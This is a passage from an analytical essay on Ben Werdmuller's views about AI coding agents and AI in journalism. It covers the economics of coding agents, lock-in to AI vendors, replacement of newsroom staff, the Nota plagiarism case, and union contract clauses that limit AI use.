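Werdmuller estimated, from his own experiments and what peers told him, that an engineer who relies on Claude Code every day would probably spend hundreds of dollars a week. Suppose the bill is $300 a week for 48 weeks. That comes to $14,400 a year, or 8% of a $180,000 salary. If the engineer's output is also worth $180,000 and rises by 20%, the gain is $36,000, or $21,600 after the vendor's fee.

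By default the employer keeps the whole $21,600, because it owns the code and the salary stays the same. A 12% raise would give that amount to the engineer. The engineer could instead work fewer hours. If the working week fell from 40 hours to 36, output would still be 8% higher than before, which would exactly cover the fee.

The Berkeley study suggests a worse outcome. If the engineer reaches the extra 20% by working 44 hours a week, about $18,000 of the gain comes from the longer hours. The tool accounts for the other $18,000 and costs $14,400.

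Werdmuller feared that employers would use the threat of replacement as a "cudgel" to hold down salaries and demand longer hours. The threat works as long as engineers believe a manager might carry it out. Dash adds that programmers have almost no history of organising, and that many see themselves as future founders and side with management. But if judgement is becoming scarce, as Werdmuller says, senior engineers should be able to ask for more. The threat would then mostly affect juniors, who have the least bargaining power.

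There is little evidence yet that pay has changed. The 2025 workplace study found no effect on earnings or hours in any occupation, although it predates the agents of 2026. Werdmuller's account also mostly leaves out customers, who may receive some of the gains. If every software company becomes more productive, competition should turn some of the $21,600 into lower prices.

The people who label training data get none of the gains, since their wages don't rise when an engineer in California becomes more productive. In *Evaluating AI*, Werdmuller wrote that workers in developing countries correct, filter and label data for AI companies, often for low pay, and that the work sometimes exposes them to traumatic material. He gave no figures and didn't say how much of this labour goes into coding models, but these workers have even less power than the engineers to claim a share of the gains.

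### Lock-in

The vendor's share could grow. In the example, the employer would still gain at any fee below $36,000, so the employer's ability to leave the vendor is the main limit on the price.

Werdmuller has been inconsistent about how easy it is to switch AI tools. In February he warned that coding agents become harder to leave the longer a team relies on them, but he also said no vendor could lock customers in yet, because source code is plain text that any rival tool can read. In July, in *American AI is locked down and proprietary. It's losing*, he called the costs of switching models "superficial" and said engineers could keep the same prompt.

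He can be right about both if the dependence is on AI in general. A team might move from Claude to a rival in an afternoon and still be unable to work without an agent, because the people who knew how have left or forgotten. Competition would protect that team if one vendor raised its prices, but not if they all did. Werdmuller believes vendors sell below cost, which would make it more likely that they all raise prices. His warning about lost skills is therefore more serious than his warning about dependence on any single vendor.

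Running models on their own machines would give employers another alternative to hosted models. In February, Werdmuller thought that most small organisations couldn't afford the hardware. By the summer, the open models were good enough. According to figue in *Conversations-32*, GLM 5.2, released in June, roughly matched a leading Anthropic model of late 2025, and Kimi K3 did better within weeks. But these models are enormous, so the hardware is still a problem. Local software can also make it hard to switch tools. Mozilla.ai's *AI Got Expensive. Now What?* points out that Ollama, a popular program for running such models, stores them in a form that other tools can't easily use.

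### Cheaper software and small builders

Companies may want much more software when it costs less, but the discussion so far treats the amount as roughly fixed. Collie, who runs a 50-person consultancy, explains in *Big Tech is laying off developers. My company just hired its first* (2026) why it hired its first traditional software developer in January 2026 and another in April. Collie reckoned that one developer with AI could do the work of three. At that rate, the engineer in the example would produce an extra $360,000 of work a year, and the employer would have good reason to hire more engineers even after giving a large raise.

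Two hires at a company that sells AI services are very weak evidence, and Collie expects developer employment to fall before it recovers. But the mechanism is plausible, and Bessen's record employment figures are consistent with it. It helps beginners less, because a company with only one developer has nobody to train a second.

Werdmuller hopes cheap software will let communities build their own social networks. In *One size fits none*, from April 2026, he recalled telling an audience in 2007 that the next version of Elgg would have no features, so that each community could assemble the network it needed. Agents could now make this much easier. A neighbourhood group could build its own site and use open protocols, the shared rules that let different programs exchange messages, to connect with people on other sites instead of starting without users. Most such groups would never have hired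 an engineer, so no developer loses work and the group keeps the benefit.

Cheap code lowers the cost of starting a site, but someone still has to moderate it, fix it and keep it secure. By June, Werdmuller wanted experts to make reliable building blocks that communities could combine, which is more realistic but brings back the need to pay experts. Later in 2026, he noted in *Link roundups* that independent tools backed by venture capital "are shutting in droves".

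### Using tools trained on "stolen work"

Werdmuller wrote that Claude Code "works really well, but it was trained using stolen work", and he still uses it. The solidarity rule he endorsed in 2023 doesn't strictly forbid this, because it concerns generated work from *other* creative fields, and a programmer who generates code competes with other programmers. His use of Claude Code is harder to reconcile with his argument about consent, because Anthropic also trained Claude on novelists' books and earns money from it whether a customer asks for a story or a program.

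Code is a partial exception, because many programmers publish their work under licences that let others reuse it, and some are glad for models to learn from it. In *Histomat of F/OSS*, from March 2026, Werdmuller agreed with one of them, Hong Minhee, who objects only when companies keep the resulting models for themselves. Werdmuller wants open models whose contributors have consented and share in the ownership, and he cited Apertus, an open model from the Swiss university ETH, as an inspiration. Such models would satisfy Hong but would not help a novelist whose book Anthropic pirated.

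He also defends coding agents on practical grounds. If employers ban them, many engineers will use them on private accounts, where nobody can protect the organisation's data. That is a good reason for a manager to provide the tools, but not for Werdmuller to choose Claude Code for his own experiments. He seems to have decided that its usefulness outweighs the way Anthropic made it. A novelist who needs a cheap cover could use the same reasoning to justify using an image generator.

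## Replacing staff to cut costs, in newsrooms and elsewhere

Werdmuller uses AI for his own coding, but in *Evaluating AI* (2025) he wrote that employers should never use it to replace a human employee. He thought it was acceptable for helping people with their work, as a spreadsheet or a grammar checker does, as long as a person stayed in control. He also tended to think that readers should never see AI output directly.

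He based the rule on models' errors and biases, but his insistence on control implies another reason. If a newspaper prints a false accusation, somebody has to explain how it happened and perhaps lose their job over it, and a model can't do either.

### Whether the reasons support "never"

People make mistakes too. If a newspaper's researchers get three facts in every hundred wrong and a model gets five wrong, the newspaper should keep its researchers. But if next year's model gets only one wrong, the same argument favours replacing them, so error rates can justify delaying the replacement but not ruling it out permanently.

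Bias is a more lasting problem. A thousand reporters have different prejudices and can correct one another. If all their newspapers rely on one model, they share its blind spots, and fewer people can notice them. That would be a worry even if the model were less biased than the average reporter. It is a reason to use several models and keep some human reporters, but not to keep every employee.

Similarly, the need for somebody to answer for the work doesn't protect every job, because one editor could answer for the output of several machines. But accountability does require a certain number of staff, since an editor who approves 200 stories a day isn't really answering for any of them.

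"Never" therefore needs a moral or political reason, such as a company's duty to the people who built it. Werdmuller cares about workers' power, but such a duty more naturally supports generous severance or a say in the decision than a permanent ban. His favourite comparison, with spreadsheets, doesn't support a ban either. In Werd I/O's *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts*, from March 2026, he wrote that replacing "AI" with "spreadsheet" makes the nonsense of AI layoffs clear. But spreadsheets took over much of the work of bookkeeping clerks, and few people think companies should have kept doing sums by hand. By November he accepted that AI would remove some jobs.

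The rule about readers also goes too far if it covers everything a newsroom publishes. A small station that posts a six-hour council meeting online probably can't pay anyone to caption it, and a deaf viewer is much better off with automatic captions that have some mistakes than with none.

### In the loop and in control

Werdmuller wanted a person to be in control of the process, not just "in the loop", which usually means approving what a machine has done. Suppose a newspaper is covering that council meeting. With a human in the loop, the software transcribes the video, selects the new parking fee as the story, and writes 400 words. An editor checks the names and the amount, then publishes the story.

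When a human is in control, the reporter decides what to look for. She asks the model to find every mention of the water contract and watches those parts of the video. She notices that a councillor left the room before the vote, phones to ask why, and then writes the story.

The editor in the first case can catch a wrong figure, but can't tell from an accurate story about parking that there was a better one about water. The editor may also miss visible mistakes. In April 2026 Werdmuller shared research in which large majorities of people accepted faulty AI answers uncritically. Keeping the reporter in control costs more, though, and an owner who bought the software to save money will notice the expense. The reporter may spend a day on a story that the editor could have approved in ten minutes.

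### Executives and demos

In June 2026, Werdmuller endorsed an explanation by Mike Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt for why some executives want to replace their staff anyway, in Werd I/O's *The honest truth about leaders who want to replace their workers*. In Masnick's account, a chief executive tries a tool like Claude Code, makes something that works, and wonders why the company needs so many people. The executive is too far from the daily work to see the expertise behind the real product.

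For example, the head of a payroll company might spend an afternoon building a payroll calculator that handles an ordinary salary perfectly. But the staff spend most of their time on cases like an employee who moved states in March, or one whose wages must be withheld under a court order. The calculator leaves out those cases because the executive has never had to deal with them.

This is a convincing account of how a bad decision happens, but it doesn't show that every AI layoff is one. An executive far from the work can miss wasted effort as well as skill, and employees have their own reasons to describe their jobs as complicated. The executive could check by running the software alongside the staff through a busy season before firing anyone.

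One education technology company did the opposite. It laid off 40 people, about a fifth of its workforce, days before its busiest time of year, according to *How AI replaced me* by Uchino-Beach (2026), who was one of the 40. An hour later the chief executive read staff a script, written by Claude, saying AI would replace the roles. The layoffs look like the mistake Masnick describes, but an employee can't easily tell whether a chief executive believes such a script or just wants a respectable reason to save money.

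### Does replacement fail?

In March and June 2026, Werdmuller argued that replacing staff with AI would fail and that employers would regret it. In November he warned instead that merely adequate AI could replace people at a profit. A better understanding of AI should lead employers to stop if replacement fails, but it won't save jobs if replacement is profitable.

Replacing reporters with AI can make a newspaper worse for its readers and still make its owner more money. Suppose a newspaper fires four reporters who earn $70,000 each, saving $280,000 a year. It pays $30,000 a year for AI tools and loses $150,000 a year in subscriptions because the paper is worse. The owner is still $100,000 a year better off.

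Werdmuller's best evidence that AI-led layoffs fail is a survey by Careerminds, a company that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. In February 2026 it polled 600 human resources professionals who had made layoffs in the previous 12 months, according to Human Resources Director's *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts*. Among organisations that had made AI-led layoffs, 32.7% had already rehired for a quarter to half of the roles they cut, and another 35.6% had rehired for more than half.

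The same figures allow a gloomier reading for workers than "two in three are rehiring" suggests. If every organisation cut 100 roles, and the remaining third each refilled fewer than 25, then between 26 and 60 of every 100 lost roles had come back and at least 40 had not. Many employers evidently cut too deeply, but it doesn't follow that they could have cut nobody.

About 21% of respondents said their layoffs had gone okay. Werdmuller suggested they might be lying, or might have employed people for repetitive data work that needed no insight. If he explains away successes like this, no survey could count against his view. The second explanation is also awkward because a day earlier, in Werd I/O's *BuzzFeed Nearing Bankruptcy After Disastrous Turn Toward AI*, he had argued that there was no such thing as unskilled labour.

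Werdmuller could be right that executives are making a mistake when they replace staff with AI, and workers could still end up worse off. The research company Forrester reported that 55% of employers regretted laying people off for AI, according to The Next Web's *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*. Forrester expected employers to quietly reverse half of such layoffs, but with the jobs coming back offshore or at much lower wages.

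Most employers across the economy report no such upheaval. In August, Tangermann (2026) reported in *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity* that more than 90% of executives in a survey said AI had had no effect on employment, and almost as many said it had not affected productivity. James and Pendell's Gallup report, *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*, found that 21% of American employees said their employer was cutting staff in the first quarter of 2026, while 34% said it was expanding. The share reporting cuts had nearly tripled between the second quarter of 2022 and late 2025. AI may have contributed, but the comparison starts before ChatGPT existed.

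These averages can hide real displacement in particular groups. The clearest sign is still the 19% employment gap that the Stanford payroll study found for young workers in exposed occupations, though its causes remain in dispute. AI's main effect so far on people who keep their jobs may be to make them miserable. Merchant (2026) writes in *The real AI jobs apocalypse* that this is mostly what AI is doing to workers, instead of replacing tens of millions of them.

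### The sales pitch to newsrooms

Werdmuller's objections to AI in journalism began with its vendors. In August 2023 he compared vendors such as Microsoft to the travelling salesman in *The Music Man*, who sells band instruments to a town and plans to leave before giving the promised lessons (Werd I/O). Vendors were telling publishers they were already late to adopt AI, although he thought few industries used the new products widely. He called this "kicking an industry that is already struggling".

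In *Anti-scale*, published on Werd I/O in February 2024, Werdmuller recalled a journalism conference where the discussion of AI had left him angry for a month. He thought newsrooms would fail if they followed a hype cycle out of fear of missing out instead of building what their communities needed.

In March 2026, Werdmuller presented BuzzFeed as a nearly "cut and dry" story of a company that turned from writers to AI and suffered for it. Its founder, Jonah Peretti, had announced in January 2023 that it would use ChatGPT to personalise its quizzes. The company closed its prize-winning news division that April, lost $57.3 million in 2025, and warned that it might not survive.

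BuzzFeed seems to have been in decline for years. Its advertising revenue fell from $205.8 million in 2021 to $91.7 million in 2025, and its monthly audience fell by 69% between April 2021 and April 2026, according to Digiday's *Media Briefing*. The company was also deep in debt. The Next Web described its layoffs under a new owner, Byron Allen, as "old-fashioned cost-cutting at a shrinking company". AI didn't rescue BuzzFeed, but a few machine-written quiz results are unlikely to have caused its decline.

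### Nota and the limits of control

Nota, an AI company that sells tools to newsrooms, launched 11 local news sites in September 2025 for places with little local reporting. It said the sites would draw on public material such as press releases and videos of council meetings. It closed them in spring 2026, after Poynter, a journalism institute, found more than 70 stories that had copied local journalists' work. The stories took material from at least 29 outlets and 53 journalists, according to Axios' *AI local news network shuts down after plagiarism found* (2026). Daniel Woodruff, a television reporter in Salt Lake City, did not know the sites had copied two of his stories until Poynter contacted him.

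In Werd I/O's *An AI company set out to fix news deserts*, Werdmuller called the plagiarism inevitable. He argued that software can report a council vote but can explain it only if somebody has already written the explanation. He assumed that Nota's editors hadn't realised their tools were drawing on other people's journalism.

Rodríguez, an editor, told Poynter that he had used Nota's tools to rewrite stories from local outlets and had published the results under his own name. He said Nota had told him the sites weren't meant to be public. He chose the material, directed the software and signed the result, which is uncomfortably close to being in control. Human control is a safeguard only if the person has professional standards and the time to follow them.

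Werdmuller is right that somebody has to do the original reporting. But an editor could have avoided plagiarism by feeding the tools a council video instead of a competitor's article, though the result might have been dull.

### The case for extra capacity

Chris Quinn edits *The Plain Dealer* in Cleveland. Some of his reporters interview people and collect information, then AI writes the story and a human edits it. *More complex by the day*, an Associated Press article (Bauder, 2026), reports that Quinn defends this as the best use of limited resources.

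Suppose three reporters each spend half their time writing. If a machine writes their stories and they need very little time to check them, they can attend nearly twice as many meetings. For a town that nobody covers, a plain story that a machine writes from a reporter's notes may be far better than nothing. Werdmuller's rule would leave that town without the story unless someone paid for another reporter.

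Reporters often discover while writing that they are missing a fact, and make another phone call. If they hand their notes to software and leave for the next meeting, they may never find the gap. The owner can also use the time saved to replace staff with the software instead of adding coverage.

Readers may not welcome the extra stories either. Benjamin Toff of the University of Minnesota told Bauder that a vast majority of Americans think it very important for newsrooms to disclose when AI has written a story, but that disclosure makes them trust the story less.

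Werdmuller prefers to use AI to help journalists before they write. One example, which Werdmuller praised in February 2024, is a tool at the news company Semafor that gave journalists more information for stories they then wrote themselves. This approach keeps the reporter's judgement but saves less time than Quinn's method.

### What a contract can protect

If replacing staff can be profitable, employees need protection that doesn't depend on persuading the owner. A union contract has made a difference at McClatchy, a newspaper company that uses a tool based on Claude to turn reporters' stories into summaries and versions for different audiences. At the unionised *Sacramento Bee*, reporters keep their names off these pieces. At the *Centre Daily Times*, which has no union, the pieces carry the reporter's name and a note about AI assistance, according to *Fighting the Machine* (2026) in the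 *Columbia Journalism Review*. A McClatchy executive said the company would use reporters' names wherever a contract didn't forbid it.

Such clauses are enforceable. Politico's contract required notice, negotiation and human oversight before certain uses of AI. Managers went ahead anyway with AI-written coverage of the Democratic convention and a tool that produced reports automatically, according to the Reuters Institute's *Like nailing jell-o to a wall*. An arbitrator ruled in November 2025 that both uses violated the contract, as CWA's *Journalists Shut Down AI Slop at POLITICO* reports.

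AI became one of the main issues in ProPublica's negotiations with its staff over a first contract. Staff walked out for 24 hours in April 2026. Their union, which represented about 150 people, wanted limits on replacing jobs with AI, along with raises and protection in layoffs. The union also accused ProPublica of imposing an AI policy without bargaining over it, according to TheWrap's *ProPublica Union Launches 24-Hour Walkout After AI Talks Stymie Contract Negotiations*. In the policy, ProPublica ruled out AI-generated photos, video and audio, and promised that staff would review any AI content before publication. Agnel Philip, who chaired the union's unit, said ProPublica had been conservative with AI but wanted staff to have a say in what came next.

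Tyson Evans, ProPublica's chief product and brand officer, told CJR that it was too soon to make guarantees in a contract that would last several years. ProPublica said it had never had layoffs, and it offered larger severance packages if AI ever caused any. Evans's objection is reasonable for rules about particular tools, which can go out of date in months, but it is weaker for a promise about jobs. If nobody knows what AI will do, either the company or its staff must bear that risk, and a company can usually bear it more easily than a reporter can.

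Werdmuller was ProPublica's senior director of technology at the time, but he did not necessarily share management's position. He seems to have made no public comment on the dispute, and none of the headlines on his blog between mid-February and early June mentions the walkout. The closest he came was saying in June that people did most of the work at his job and used AI, if at all, as an assistive tool.

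ProPublica staff ratified a four-year contract in July. It requires the newsroom to maintain an AI policy that commits to transparency and human involvement, and it creates a committee where staff can discuss technology, according to NewsGuild's *ProPublica Guild wins first contract on third anniversary of its union recognition*. The union's summary does not list a ban on AI layoffs.

Another clause may matter more because it covers anyone ProPublica lays off, for any reason. They go on a recall list for 14 months and have priority for new openings. A manager can easily evade a ban on AI layoffs by blaming the budget, but the recall list would still apply. The list also helps if an employer regrets its cuts, the outcome Forrester expects, because the employer has to consider its former staff first, and the contract's $75,000 salary floor limits how cheaply it can rehire them.

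Employers can also shrink a newsroom without firing anyone by not replacing people who quit. *The New Republic*'s contract bars management from filling vacant union jobs with AI, according to MediaPost's *'The New Republic' Staff Approves 3-Year Contract*. Most newsrooms have no such rule. In March 2026, only 57 of the NewsGuild's 283 American contracts mentioned AI, Bauder reported.

The contract at *Current Affairs*, a left-wing magazine, comes closest to Werdmuller's own rule. It lets journalists use AI in their work, but not to write or illustrate. In *Current Affairs says it's banning AI* (Werdmuller, 2026), he called this "entirely reasonable" and expected it to produce better journalism and more secure jobs. He wrote this in October, after leaving ProPublica, and didn't mention the dispute there. The ban on AI illustrations also makes the solidarity rule he endorsed in 2023 an obligation,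 because writers can't use AI to save the magazine money at an illustrator's expense.

He added that the magazine could no longer publish quickly or in large volumes, which he considered an advantage. It probably is for a magazine that sells essays, but it might not be for a newspaper with two reporters and forty council meetings to cover. He was also too optimistic when he wrote that there was "no way to back out". Union contracts expire, and if *Current Affairs* runs short of money, its managers can ask for different terms in the next contract.
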